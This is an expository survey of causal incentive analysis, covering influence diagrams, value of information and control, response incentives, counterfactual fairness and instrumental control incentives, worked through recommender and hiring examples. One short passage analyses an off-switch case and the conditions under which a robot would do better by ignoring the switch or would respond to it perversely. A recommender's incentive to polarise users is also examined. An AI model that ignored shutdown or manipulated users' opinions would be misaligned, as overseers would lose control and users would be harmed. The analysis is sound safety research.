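The process also represents the agent's memory explicitly. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent acts over time without seeing the full state of the world. Researchers typically solve a POMDP by assuming that the agent combines all its past observations into up-to-date beliefs. In Benthall and Lujan's processes, by contrast, the agent remembers only what the modeller gives it variables to store. It may have no memory, a single bit, or a choice of how accurately to remember, giving up some utility for greater accuracy. Benthall and Lujan conclude that their processes are strictly more expressive than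 POMDPs, but this depends on treating perfect memory as part of a POMDP rather than as part of the usual way of solving one.

These processes can model a recommender that gradually shifts a user's opinions over many sessions, but the same graph must apply in every period. Benthall and Lujan define no incentives for these processes, so determining whether such a recommender has an incentive to polarise its users still requires extending the single-decision definitions.

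In 2021, James Fox and colleagues released PyCID, an open-source Python library that implements causal influence diagrams. Benthall and Lujan are developing a separate library, scikit-agent, for their own models.

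## Which questions about an agent need which level of causal model?

Many questions about an agent do not need a full SCIM. Each level of the causal hierarchy has a model that can contain agents, and the lower levels take less knowledge to build. Hammond and colleagues arrange these models by level and by number of agents:

| Level | No agent | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations | Bayesian network | Influence diagram | Multi-agent influence diagram |
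| Interventions | Causal Bayesian network | Causal influence diagram | Causal game |
| Counterfactuals | Structural causal model | Structural causal influence model | Structural causal game |

A multi-agent influence diagram gives each agent its own decision and utility nodes. In a causal game, the arrows also represent causal effects, and a structural causal game adds a function for every variable except the decisions. The causal influence diagram in this table includes probabilities as well as a graph. Each model can answer every question that the models above it in its column can answer. Influence diagrams fit the top row only loosely. They already represent the effects of the agents' own decisions, so Hammond and colleagues place them between the first two levels.

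### Changes before and after the agent chooses

When a causal model includes an agent, the question "what happens if this variable is fixed?" can have two reasonable answers, depending on whether the agent learns of the change and chooses its policy again. Ordinary causal models do not have this complication. In the polarisation example, the recommender's best policy is to show everyone the polarising post, for an expected click rate of 0.5. Suppose someone makes polarisation impossible by fixing *O* = 0. If the recommender keeps its policy, the click rate falls to 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If it learns of the change and chooses again, it shows the neutral post and the click rate is 0.4.

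Hammond and colleagues distinguish post-policy questions from pre-policy questions. To answer a post-policy question, we find the agent's policy and then alter the model. For a pre-policy question, we alter the model first and then find the policy. The difference is whether the agent knows about the change when it picks its policy. For example, if engineers train a recommender on users who can be polarised and deploy it to users who cannot, the recommender keeps its old policy until someone retrains it.

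An agent with a fixed policy can still respond to a change that affects one of its observations. Suppose the recommender observes susceptibility and shows the polarising post only to susceptible users. If a user is made non-susceptible, she sees the neutral post instead, and her click rate is 0.4 whether the change comes before the policy is chosen (pre-policy) or after (post-policy). If the recommender can't observe susceptibility, making every user non-susceptible gives a click rate of 0.4 pre-policy but 0.3 post-policy.

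### The mechanised graph

A mechanised graph represents both kinds of change in one diagram. It gives every variable an extra parent, called a mechanism node, which determines how that variable depends on its other parents. For a decision *D*, this node is the decision rule $\Pi_D$, which is the agent's policy if the agent makes only one decision. For any other variable *V*, it is a parameter node $\Theta_V$, which contains the probabilities of *V* given its other parents.

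The recommender's mechanised graph therefore has four new nodes, $\Pi_D$, $\Theta_S$, $\Theta_O$ and $\Theta_U$. It also has arrows from the three parameter nodes to $\Pi_D$, because the best policy depends on how many users are susceptible, how posts change opinions, and how posts and opinions affect clicks. A post-policy intervention fixes *O* itself and does not change the mechanism nodes. A pre-policy intervention sets $\Theta_O$ to "opinion is always 0", which affects clicks both through opinion and through the recommender's choice of policy.

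Hammond and colleagues say that changing a variable and changing its mechanism are "essentially equivalent" when there is only one agent. That holds if the policy stays the same, but the recommender is a single agent, and the two changes give different results (0.3 and 0.4).

Causal models usually assume that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. Agents that choose their policies based on the other mechanisms violate this assumption, so their decision rules need incoming arrows. Some mechanisms don't affect the choice of policy, and a test based on d-separation identifies arrows that can be left out.

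The modeller must also specify how agents choose. Modellers usually assume that each agent picks a best response, a policy that maximises its expected utility given everyone else's policies. They could instead assume that each agent settles for any policy within some margin of the best. Either way, several policies may qualify, so the model assigns each agent a set of acceptable decision rules.

### Six questions about a worker and a firm

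Hammond and colleagues illustrate the levels with a job market. A worker is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and decides whether to go to university. A firm sees only whether she went, and decides whether to hire her. The worker gains 5 from a job. Going to university lowers her payoff by 1 if she is hard-working and by 2 if she is lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from rejecting a hard worker.

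If both choose best responses, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing policy alone. This game has three kinds:

- **Nobody goes to university.** The firm hires workers without degrees. It never meets a graduate, so any policy towards graduates is equally good for it. The worker's expected utility is 5.
- **Some hard workers go.** Hard workers go half the time and lazy workers never do. The firm hires every graduate and 80% of the rest. The worker's expected utility is 4.
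- **Everybody goes.** The firm hires graduates and would hire at most 60% of workers without a degree. The worker's expected utility is 3.5.

A question can therefore have several answers, one for each equilibrium that is consistent with it. Hammond and colleagues pose one post-policy and one pre-policy question at each level:

| Level | Timing | Question | Worker's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
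| Prediction | Post-policy | The worker went to university. How well off is she? | 3.5 or 4 |
| Prediction | Pre-policy | The worker's policy is always to go. How well off is she? | 3.5 |
| Intervention | Post-policy | Someone forces the worker to go, and the firm doesn't know. How well off is she? | −1.5 to 3.5 |
| Intervention | Pre-policy | A lottery sends half of all workers, and the firm knows. How well off is the worker? | 4.25 |
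| Counterfactual | Post-policy | The worker didn't go. How well off would she have been if she had? | −1.5 to 3.5 |
| Counterfactual | Pre-policy | The worker's policy is never to go. How well off would she be if it were always to go? | 3.5 |

The two ranges come from the equilibrium in which nobody goes to university. If the firm's policy is to reject graduates, a worker forced to go loses an average of 1.5 by going and gets no job. If its policy is to hire them, she gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Hammond and colleagues report only the two ends of the range for the intervention and only 3.5 for the counterfactual, but the full ranges follow from the equilibria they list.

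The post-policy and pre-policy interventions in the table impose different behaviour on the worker, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the firm's knowledge. Forcing every worker to go to university, with and without the firm knowing, does isolate it. If the firm knows, it expects half of all graduates to be hard-working, which is enough to make hiring worthwhile, so it hires them all and the worker gets 3.5. If the firm doesn't know, the worker could get as little as −1.5.

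In the equilibrium where some hard workers go to university, a counterfactual gives a different result from an intervention. Forcing a randomly chosen worker to go gives her an average payoff of 3.5. But a worker who chose not to go is lazy with probability 2/3, so a degree would have cost her 5/3 on average and left her with about 3.33.

### What counterfactuals about policies require

A structural causal game must also specify how agents randomise, because policies that use noise differently can produce the same decision probabilities. Hammond and colleagues assume that an agent draws independent noise for each decision rule and each set of observations. In the earlier example, where a recommender chose posts by tossing a coin, changing a user's susceptibility would then mean a new toss, so the post would change half the time. This convention makes counterfactuals well defined, but Hammond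 and colleagues note that many other conventions would fit the same behaviour.

Pre-policy counterfactuals raise a further difficulty when there are several equilibria. Evidence may show which equilibrium the agents are in, but after an intervention on the mechanisms they may choose their policies again. Hammond and colleagues consider two rules. The simpler one recomputes every policy and ignores what the evidence showed about the old ones. The other keeps any policy the intervention cannot affect and recomputes the rest. They adopt the simpler rule but acknowledge that it can discard relevant information. If an intervention doesn't affect how an agent chooses its policy, what we knew about that policy should still hold.

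### When only some agents know

In Hammond and colleagues' framework, either every agent can adapt to an intervention or none can. In *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024) allow each agent to know about a different set of changes. For example, the worker may have another job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a new hiring quota that it hasn't told her about.

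They build every intervention from four basic operations: changing how a variable is set, changing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. They arrange these operations in batches, so that each agent knows the game as it stands after some number of batches. A later batch may undo an earlier one, which lets them model two agents who each know something the other doesn't.

One works out the result batch by batch. After each batch of changes, one finds an equilibrium and fixes the policies of the agents that will learn of no further changes. The other agents can choose again after the next batch. The question is post-policy for an agent that learns of none of the changes and pre-policy for an agent that learns of all of them.

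Mishra and colleagues apply this to commitment, in which one player fixes a policy in advance. In the following game, a leader chooses a row and a follower chooses a column, and neither sees the other's choice. The leader's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, and the follower's best response to Top is Left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to Bottom and the follower knows, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 3. If the follower doesn't know, it still plays Left and the leader gets 1. (Mishra and colleagues give 2 for this case, which does not match their payoffs.) If the leader openly commits to a fair coin toss between the rows, the follower again plays Right and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

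The effect of an intervention on the leader's policy depends on whether the follower knows about it. The causal graph of the game alone therefore does not determine the effect, and the modeller must also specify who knows what. The calculation is intractable in general, and Mishra and colleagues demonstrate it only on small examples.

### Value of information

Value of information and value of control are older than the incentive concepts Everitt and colleagues introduced, and neither needs counterfactuals. Both are pre-policy concepts because they measure how well the agent could do if it chose its policy knowing about the change.

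A variable has value of information if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by observing it before deciding. Everitt and colleagues define this by comparing two versions of the model, one with an arrow from the variable *X* to the decision and one without. *X* has value of information if

$$\mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X\not\to D}) < \mathcal{V}^*(\mathcal{M}_{X\to D}),$$

where $\mathcal{V}^*$ is the highest expected utility any policy can achieve.

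In the polarisation example, observing susceptibility raises the best click rate the recommender can achieve from 0.5 to 0.55. The recommender gains only if it changes its policy, since showing everyone the polarising post would still give 0.5. Calculating the gain requires knowing the share of susceptible users and the average click rate for each combination of post and user type, but not what would happen if someone changed a user's susceptibility or opinion.

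The causal direction between chance variables therefore doesn't matter. In the first recommender example, observing the user's history raises the best expected utility from 0.5 to 0.8 whether taste causes history or history causes taste.

The definition doesn't apply to descendants of the decision. The recommender can't observe how a post changes a user's opinion before choosing the post, and an arrow from opinion to the decision would create a cycle. Howard's canonical form avoids this problem by considering the value of knowing a mapping variable, such as a patient's type. But that value can depend on counterfactual assumptions. In the earlier example of patients who follow or defy medical advice, suppose the physician wants as many patients as possible to take the drug. Recommending it to everyone gets 70% to take it under both sets of shares. In the first set, 10% of patients are defiers,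 so a physician who knew each patient's type could advise them against the drug and reach 80%. The second set has no defiers, so knowing the types has no value, yet no trial could distinguish the two sets.

Often one knows the graph but not the numbers. A graph admits value of information for a variable X if X has value of information in at least one SCIM compatible with the graph. Suppose the graph has a single decision D, and X is not a descendant of D. Then the graph admits value of information for X if and only if, after adding an arrow from X to D, X is d-connected to at least one utility node downstream of D, given D and the other observations.

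In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn. He knows the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. The forecast has value of information because it helps predict the weather, which affects the grass. The newspaper has none, because nothing connects it to the grass except his decision.

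With a single agent, extra information can't reduce the best achievable utility, because the agent can ignore it. With several agents it can, because an adversary who knows that you have more information may act more cautiously, as Everitt and colleagues note in the same post. They also report a condition for analysing one decision on its own, that no other mechanism should adapt to the change in question. An adversary who changes policy in response to your new information violates this condition.

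### Value of control

A variable has value of control if the agent could achieve a higher expected utility by choosing how that variable is set. Everitt and colleagues let the agent pick a new function $g^X$ for the variable as well as a policy. For control of *X* to be worth something, this extra choice must raise the best result the agent can reach:

$$\max_{\pi,\,g^X}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] > \max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}],$$

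where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of the utility nodes and the subscript shows that $g^X$ has replaced the variable's usual function.

If the recommender could set opinions directly, it would polarise every user and show only neutral posts, raising the click rate from 0.5 to 0.8. Part of this gain comes from the new policy, because polarising every user but still showing polarising posts would raise the rate only to 0.7. Making every user susceptible would also raise the click rate from 0.5 to 0.7, although nothing in the model lets the recommender influence susceptibility. A variable can therefore have value of control even if the agent cannot influence it.

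Calculating value of control requires knowing the effects of interventions. Data from the recommender's normal operation can't show how often a polarised user would click on a neutral post, because no policy produces that case, but an experiment that changed users' opinions directly could. Likewise, in the earlier example of two diagrams that differ by a missing edge, the machine's condition has value of control only in the true diagram.

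A soft intervention replaces one function with another, so it can do more than fix a variable at a constant. Suppose the first recommender could choose how history depends on taste. The best expected utility would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 if it fixed the history at "politics" for everyone, because the history would then be useless as evidence of taste. The best expected utility would rise to 1 if it made the history always match the user's taste. Mr Jones might likewise want to control the forecast to make it more accurate.

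The new function can use only the old function's inputs, which are the variable's parents and its own noise. The test for value of control in a single-decision graph first removes every arrow into the decision from an observation that fails the value-of-information test. The graph admits value of control for a variable other than the decision if and only if a directed path from that variable to a utility node remains. Mr Jones's graph does not admit value of control for the newspaper, because the newspaper's only path to the grass runs through an observation he can ignore.

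### Why soft interventions need no counterfactuals

It may seem odd that soft interventions belong to the second level, since in a SCIM they replace one deterministic function with another and leave the noise as it was. But each noise variable affects only its own node and is independent of the rest. Averaging over the noise for *X* turns the new function into ordinary probabilities, $g(x\mid \mathrm{pa}_X)$, and the joint distribution becomes

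$$P_g(v_1,\dots,v_n)=g(x\mid \mathrm{pa}_X)\prod_{V_i\neq X}P(v_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i),$$

where the policy supplies the factor for the decision. This is the formula for a causal Bayesian network with one factor replaced. Different functions that give the same probabilities lead to the same expected utility. The agent also gains nothing from noise in the new function, for the same reason that it gains nothing from randomising its policy.

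This argument requires the noise terms to be independent. Suppose half of all users are cheerful and click only if they are polarised, while the rest click only if they are not. If the modeller leaves mood out of the graph, mood becomes part of the noise for both opinion and clicks. Polarising everyone or no one gets clicks from half the users. But if a new function for opinion used the mood information in the noise to polarise only the cheerful users, everyone would click.

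An experiment that set opinions without recording mood would find that polarised and unpolarised users both click 50% of the time. It would find the same if every click were a coin toss unrelated to mood, in which case controlling opinion would be worth nothing. With mood left out of the model, the value of control would depend on how each user would respond to both opinions, which is a counterfactual question. Everitt and colleagues' definition of a SCIM rules this out by requiring the modeller to draw mood as a node. If mood also has an arrow to opinion, the new function for opinion can use mood, and an experiment that records mood can measure the gain.

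With independent noise, a question requires a counterfactual only when it compares what happens with and without the change under the same noise setting. A response incentive requires this comparison because it depends on whether an individual decision would have been different, while value of control compares only two averages.

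## When must an optimal decision respond to a variable?

If the recommender can observe whether a user is susceptible to polarisation, its only optimal policy is the selective one, *D* = *S*, which shows the polarising post only to susceptible users. Changing a user's susceptibility before the recommender observes it would change the post the user sees. Carey and colleagues call this a response incentive. They introduced the concept because a variable can have value of information without influencing an agent's behaviour. A pilot would benefit from knowing the plane's altitude even if the altitude sensors were permanently broken, but no policy could use it.

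### The definition

In a model with one decision, a policy responds to a chance variable *X* if there is some intervention do(*X* = *x*) and some noise setting ε for which

$$D_x(\varepsilon)\neq D(\varepsilon).$$

*X* has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. For the recommender, the only optimal policy is *D* = *S*. In any noise setting ε where the user is susceptible, this policy gives *D*(ε) = 1, but under do(*S* = 0) it gives $D_0(\varepsilon)=0$. The decision changes, so *S* has a response incentive.

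The definition requires only that *some* intervention on the variable change the decision. If a recommender treats users under 18 differently, changing a user's age from 30 to 40 doesn't affect which post she is shown, but changing it to 15 does, which satisfies the requirement.

The definition also requires the decision to change in only *some* noise setting, so a variable has a response incentive whether it would alter every decision or one in a million.

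A variable has a response incentive only if *every* optimal policy responds to it, which matters when several policies tie for optimal. In the example where a recommender guesses a user's taste from the last click, suppose the click matched the taste only half the time. Showing the topic of the last click would then be optimal, but so would showing politics regardless of the click, so the user's history would have no response incentive.

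A response incentive is a counterfactual concept because the two decisions being compared share the same noise, including any randomness in the policy. The earlier policy that swapped heads and tails for susceptible users therefore counts as responding to susceptibility, even though it showed every user the polarising post half the time.

Carey later extended the definition to sets of variables and to soft interventions. Allowing soft interventions doesn't change which variables have a response incentive, because for any given noise setting the new function produces some value, and fixing the variable at that value has the same effect. But a set can have a response incentive even if none of its members does. Suppose the recommender cannot observe *S* directly but sees two questionnaires that both report it perfectly. One optimal policy follows the first questionnaire and another follows the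 second, so neither questionnaire has a response incentive. The pair does have one, because changing both answers would change the post under every optimal policy.

### How it differs from value of information

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical university that uses a model to predict applicants' grades. In the example, race affects which high school an applicant attends, the school affects her education, and her education affects her grade. Gender affects none of these. The model's inputs are the applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

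Suppose there are two equally large racial groups and two schools. The first school takes 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, and everyone else attends the second school. At the first school 70% of students go on to get high grades, and at the second 40% do. The best policy is to predict a high grade for students from the first school and a low grade for the rest, which is right 65% of the time.

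Race has no value of information here, because it doesn't help predict the grade once the school is known. But race has a response incentive. The groups attend the schools at different rates, so some students would have gone to the other school if their race had been different, and the model would then have made the opposite prediction for them.

If the university hides the school from the model, the situation reverses. Race no longer affects anything the model sees, so no policy can respond to it. But the model would now benefit from knowing it:

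| What the model sees | Best accuracy | Best accuracy if it also saw race | Value of information for race | Response incentive on race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and school | 65% | 65% | No | Yes |
| Gender only | 55% | 59% | Yes | No |

Everitt and colleagues present value of information and response incentives as extensions of the same idea. An observation the agent needs both provides useful information and influences its decision. Value of information extends the first property to variables the agent doesn't observe, and response incentives extend the second. Even an observed variable, however, can have value of information without a response incentive. Suppose the recommender receives each user's susceptibility as an encrypted message, along with a random key. The message is useless without the key, so the key has value of information. But if someone changes the key before the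 message is encrypted, the message changes too, and decrypting it gives the same susceptibility as before. The recommender then chooses the same post, so the key has no response incentive.

### The graphical test

As with the earlier concepts, one can sometimes rule out a response incentive from the graph alone. An observation is nonrequisite if it fails the graphical test for value of information. To get the minimal reduction of the graph, one deletes the arrows from all nonrequisite observations into the decision, as in the test for value of control. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits a response incentive on *X* if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from *X* to the decision.

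In the grade example, gender is connected to accuracy only through the prediction, so it is nonrequisite and the minimal reduction removes its arrow to the prediction. The arrow from high school stays because high school is also connected to accuracy through education and grade. The minimal reduction therefore has a path from race through high school to the prediction but no path from gender, so the graph admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

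### Why the test never misses an incentive

Suppose the minimal reduction has no directed path from *X* to *D*. Finding one optimal policy that doesn't respond to *X* is enough to show that *X* has no response incentive.

1. **Ignore the nonrequisite observations.** Given the requisite observations, the others do not affect the expected utility of any decision. A policy that picks a best decision using only the requisite observations is therefore optimal.
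2. **Trace the effects of *X*.** Under this policy, *X* could affect the decision only along a directed path that ends in a requisite observation. By assumption there is no such path.
3. **Compare the decisions.** Changing *X* therefore leaves the decision as it was for every noise setting, so $D_x(\varepsilon)=D(\varepsilon)$ throughout.

The first step relies on a property of d-separation: if each nonrequisite observation is useless given all the others, then all of them together are useless given the requisite ones. Numerical uselessness doesn't have this property. Each of the two questionnaires is useless given the other, but deleting both would leave the recommender with no information. The graphical test keeps both because each is connected to clicks through susceptibility.

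Everitt and colleagues instead construct the policy in the first step by taking any optimal policy and having it act as if the nonrequisite observations always had one particular combination of values. This can fail if that combination never occurs with some values of the requisite observations, since an optimal policy may do anything in situations that never arise. Picking a best decision directly avoids this problem.

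### Why the test cannot be improved

The other half of the theorem states that whenever the path exists, some model with that graph has the response incentive. Everitt and colleagues prove it by building such a model. In the simplest case, the agent has to match the sign of a hidden coin:

- *C* is a fair coin with values −1 and 1, which the agent cannot see.
- *X* = 1 always.
- *W* = *X* × *C* is the agent's only observation.
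- *D* can be −1, 0 or 1, and the utility is *U* = *C* × *D*.

Since *X* is 1, the observation *W* reveals the coin. The optimal policy is *D* = *W*, which always gives a utility of 1.

If *X* is set to 0, the observation is 0 however the coin landed. The new decision $D_0$ is then independent of the coin, so the average of $C\times D_0$ is 0 under any policy. Under an optimal policy, the average of *C* × *D* is 1. Since these averages differ, $D_0$ and *D* must differ for at least one noise setting under every optimal policy, so *X* has a response incentive.

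In more complicated graphs, an observation may be connected to utility only through colliders. The construction then uses several hidden coins and extra observations that show whether two coins match. For example, if *W* shows the first coin and another observation shows the product of the first and second, the agent can multiply the two observations to get the second coin, which it has to match.

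The theorem guarantees only that some model with the graph has the response incentive. If 60% of students at the second school also got high grades, the best policy would be to predict a high grade for everyone. There would then be no response incentive on race, although the graph would be the same.

### Counterfactual fairness

A policy is counterfactually fair, by a definition that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, if changing a sensitive attribute would not change the probability of any decision. Formally, for a sensitive attribute *A*,

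$$\Pr_\pi(D_{a'}=d\mid \mathrm{pa}^D,a)=\Pr_\pi(D=d\mid \mathrm{pa}^D,a)$$

for every decision *d*, every alternative value *a′*, and every combination of observations $\mathrm{pa}^D$ and attribute *a* that can occur. The left-hand side is a counterfactual probability, which one calculates by abduction, action and prediction as before.

A policy can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute *A* only if *A* is an ancestor of the decision. In the grade example, this is true of both race and gender, so a badly chosen policy could be unfair with respect to either. Everitt and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy is fair towards *A* exactly when there is no response incentive on *A*.

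The simple direction is that without a response incentive on the attribute, some optimal policy is fair. That policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes, so the probabilities of its decisions don't change either.

For the other direction, suppose some optimal policy is fair. It may still respond to the attribute, as the policy that swaps heads and tails does, because fairness constrains only the probabilities. The proof therefore replaces it with a deterministic policy. With the possible decisions listed in any fixed order, the new policy picks, for each set of observations, the first decision that the old policy would take with positive probability. The new policy is also optimal, because an optimal policy randomises only between equally good decisions. According to the proof, since the old policy was fair, the same decisions were possible before and after changing the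 attribute, so the new policy picks the same one both times and doesn't respond to the attribute.

That last step can fail. Suppose half of all applicants pass a course, and a model predicts whether each applicant will pass. Applicants inherit their group, 0 or 1, from their parents. An applicant's file is blank if she and her parents are all in group 0. Otherwise, it shows whether she will pass. The model predicts correctly when the file shows the outcome and tosses a coin when the file is blank, which is optimal.

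This policy is counterfactually fair. An applicant with a blank file has a 50% chance of being predicted to pass. Had she been in group 1, her file would have shown her true result, which is also a pass with probability 50%. Moving an applicant from group 1 to group 0 would not blank her file, because her parents would still be in group 1. But the group has a response incentive. An optimal policy predicts the true result when the file shows it, and no policy can always do so from a blank file. So under every optimal policy, some applicants would have received a different prediction had they been in group 1.

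The proof overlooks that changing the attribute can turn one set of observations into any of several others. A blank file could have become either a "pass" file or a "fail" file. Both predictions are possible across the two files, but only one is possible for each. The theorem does hold if the attribute has no parents in the graph and every value of the attribute and of the noise has positive probability. The reasoning then also works backwards from each changed file to the original, so the possible decisions must be the same for both. Race and gender meet the first condition in the grade example.

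### Is a response to a sensitive attribute always unfair?

To remove the response incentive on race, Everitt and colleagues suggest hiding the high school from the model. With the illustrative numbers, this lowers its accuracy from 65% to 55%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether using the school was unfair. Carey and colleagues note that counterfactual fairness is often criticized for classifying a decision as unfair even when an attribute such as race affects it only through a feature that is reasonable to use. They suggest that a decision problem creates an incentive for unfairness only if the attribute has both value of information and a response incentive. By this standard, the original grade model has no incentive for unfairness, because race has no value of information once the model knows the school.

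But an employer can discriminate on an attribute without any response incentive on it. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, consider an employer who wants staff who will work long hours, and who guesses from application materials which applicants will later take parental leave. The leave comes after the application and doesn't affect it, so every hiring policy is counterfactually fair with respect to leave, including one that rejects applicants likely to take it. The combined standard would therefore miss this case too.

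Jørgensen and colleagues instead assess the employer's utility function. They choose features that would be legitimate to use, such as the quality of an applicant's future work, and imagine that the employer could observe them. If knowing about parental leave would still be useful to the employer, the utility function is unfair. This test detects the employer's motive, but someone has to decide which features are legitimate. A response incentive requires no such judgement, but it shows only whether the attribute influences the decision, not whether the agent is trying to infer it.

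### When a response is wanted

An AI system should respond to its off-switch, so a response incentive is desirable here. Suppose a robot has a task that is harmful 20% of the time. Completing the task is worth 10 if it is harmless and −20 if it is harmful. Shutting down is worth 0. An overseer presses the off-switch exactly when the task is harmful. A robot that ignores the switch gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, while one that obeys gets 8. Every optimal policy therefore obeys the switch, so the switch has a response incentive.

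The robot's incentive to respond to the switch depends on the overseer's judgement and on the robot's objective. If the overseer also pressed the switch in more than half of the harmless cases, the robot would do better on average by ignoring it. If the robot received a utility of 10 for completing the task whether or not it did harm, the graph would have no arrow from harm to utility. The switch would then be nonrequisite, and the graph alone would show that the robot had no incentive to respond.

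As with race in the grade example, the graph alone cannot show that the incentive is present. A response incentive also does not ensure the right response. A robot rewarded for doing harm would also respond to the switch, but by shutting down when it was not pressed and carrying on when it was. Carey acknowledges that obedience depends on exactly how the decision responds, which the graphical tests cannot determine.

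## When does an agent gain utility by controlling a variable?

A variable such as susceptibility can have value of control even though the recommender cannot influence it, so value of control is a poor predictor of what an agent will do.

In 2019, Everitt and others defined an "intervention incentive" as positive value of control. Carey and colleagues object that this includes events an agent cannot bring about. A chess program, for example, would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. They propose a new concept that also accounts for what the agent's decision can affect.

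To tell whether a decision affects utility through a variable, one has to follow its effect through the variable to utility under a single setting of the noise. Checking separately that the decision affects the variable and that the variable affects utility isn't enough. Suppose posts can polarise susceptible users, but these users click at the same rate whatever their opinion. Other users would click more if they were polarised, but no post can polarise them. Posts change opinions and opinions change clicks, but never in the same person, so posts have no effect on clicks through opinion.

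### Nested counterfactuals

A nested counterfactual is a potential response in which one variable takes the value it would have had under a different intervention. For opinion and clicks,

$$U_{O_d}(\varepsilon)=U_o(\varepsilon),\quad\text{where } o=O_d(\varepsilon).$$

We first set the post to *d* and compute the user's opinion, *o*. We then return to the model in which the policy chooses the post, fix the user's opinion at *o*, and compute the click rate using the same noise. So *d* affects clicks only through the user's opinion.

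Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer whose decision whether to put a lecture online affects both attendance and test results. A nested counterfactual can describe how students would do on the test if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online.

The recommender's best policy is to show everyone the polarising post. Let *d* be the neutral post. A susceptible user would not have become polarised after the neutral post, so *o* = 0. If she has that opinion but still sees the polarising post, her click rate is 0.3 instead of 0.7. A user who isn't susceptible has the same opinion after either post, so her click rate stays at 0.3. The average click rate is therefore 0.3, compared with 0.5 under the policy itself.

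### The definition

Everitt and colleagues say that there is an instrumental control incentive on *X* in a decision context $\mathrm{pa}^D$ if, for every optimal policy π\*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D]\neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}\mid \mathrm{pa}^D].$$

A decision context is one combination of values of the variables the agent observes. The recommender observes nothing, so it has only one context. Since 0.3 differs from 0.5, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinion. It has none on susceptibility, because *S* is the same whichever post it shows.

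Under the selective policy, which is optimal if the recommender can observe susceptibility, the incentive depends on the context. It is present for susceptible users, because giving them the opinions they would have had after the neutral post lowers their click rate from 0.7 to 0.3. It is absent for everyone else, because neither post changes their opinions.

A response incentive requires only one noise setting in which the decision changes, but this definition compares averages, so effects on different users can cancel. If polarisation raised the click rate by 0.4 for half the susceptible users and lowered it by 0.4 for the other half, a recommender that couldn't tell the two groups apart would have no incentive to control opinion.

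Carey extends the definition to sets of variables, which matters when a decision affects utility through several variables. Suppose the polarising post changes a susceptible user's opinion and also makes her angry, and either change is enough to raise her click rate by 0.4. Undoing only one leaves her click rate the same, so there is no incentive on opinion or anger alone. Undoing both lowers the average click rate from 0.5 to 0.3, so there is an incentive on the pair.

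### Direct and indirect effects

Everitt and colleagues point out that the incentive corresponds to what Judea Pearl calls a natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through *X*, under every optimal policy. The effect is "natural" because each user has the opinion she would have had after seeing the other post, rather than one opinion fixed for all users.

Combining each post with the opinions that would follow either post gives four click rates:

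| Post the user sees | Opinion is as it would be after | Not susceptible | Susceptible | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarising | the polarising post | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Polarising | the neutral post | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Neutral | the polarising post | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Neutral | the neutral post | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The optimal policy gives a utility of 0.5. Changing only the opinions to those after the neutral post gives 0.3, so the natural indirect effect of switching to the neutral post is −0.2. Changing only the post gives 0.6, so the natural direct effect is +0.1. Changing both gives 0.4, so the total effect is −0.1.

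The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here only because the post and the opinion contribute separately to the click rate. If polarised users instead clicked more only on polarising posts, so that *U* = 0.4 − 0.1*D* + 0.4*DO*, the indirect effect would still be −0.2 and the total effect −0.1, but the direct effect would be −0.1.

Both natural effects are counterfactual by definition because they combine one user's responses to two different posts. For some graphs, though, experiments are enough to determine the average effects.

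### Which alternative decision?

Neither Everitt and colleagues nor Carey's thesis specifies whether the inequality in the formula must hold for every alternative decision *d* or only for some. It can't be required for every *d*, because if a deterministic policy already chooses *d* in the given context, then $X_d$ is *X* and the two sides are equal. Some optimal policy is always deterministic, so the agent would never have an incentive to control any variable.

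Carey and colleagues' earlier version explicitly requires that, for every optimal policy, there is a context that can occur and an alternative decision for which the two averages differ. The alternative can therefore depend on the policy. But one could also read the later formula as requiring a single *d* that works for all optimal policies.

These two readings can give different answers when policies tie. Suppose exactly a quarter of users are susceptible, so that both posts have an average click rate of 0.4.

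- If the policy is to show everyone the polarising post, giving users the opinions they would have had after the neutral post lowers the average to 0.3.
- If the policy is to show everyone the neutral post, giving users the opinions they would have had after the polarising post raises the average to 0.5.

For each policy, the alternative that matters is the post it does not show, so no single *d* works for both policies. There is therefore an incentive on opinion in the explicit version, but not if *d* must be the same for both policies. The explicit version fits better with Everitt and colleagues' explanation of the concept. They imagine that the agent could choose its influence on *X* independently of its other effects, and ask, "would that choice matter?" In this example it would matter whichever post the recommender shows.

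The earlier version also lets the context depend on the policy, while the later one holds it fixed. This makes no difference with a single decision, because if every context had an optimal decision with no effect through *X*, combining those decisions would give an optimal policy with no such effect in any context.

### The graphical test

A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through *X*. In the recommender's graph, opinion is on such a path, but susceptibility is not. The click rate also meets the condition because *X* can be the utility node at the end of the path. Unlike the tests for value of control and response incentives, this test does not require deleting nonrequisite observations first, because a directed path that starts at the decision can't include any arrows into it.

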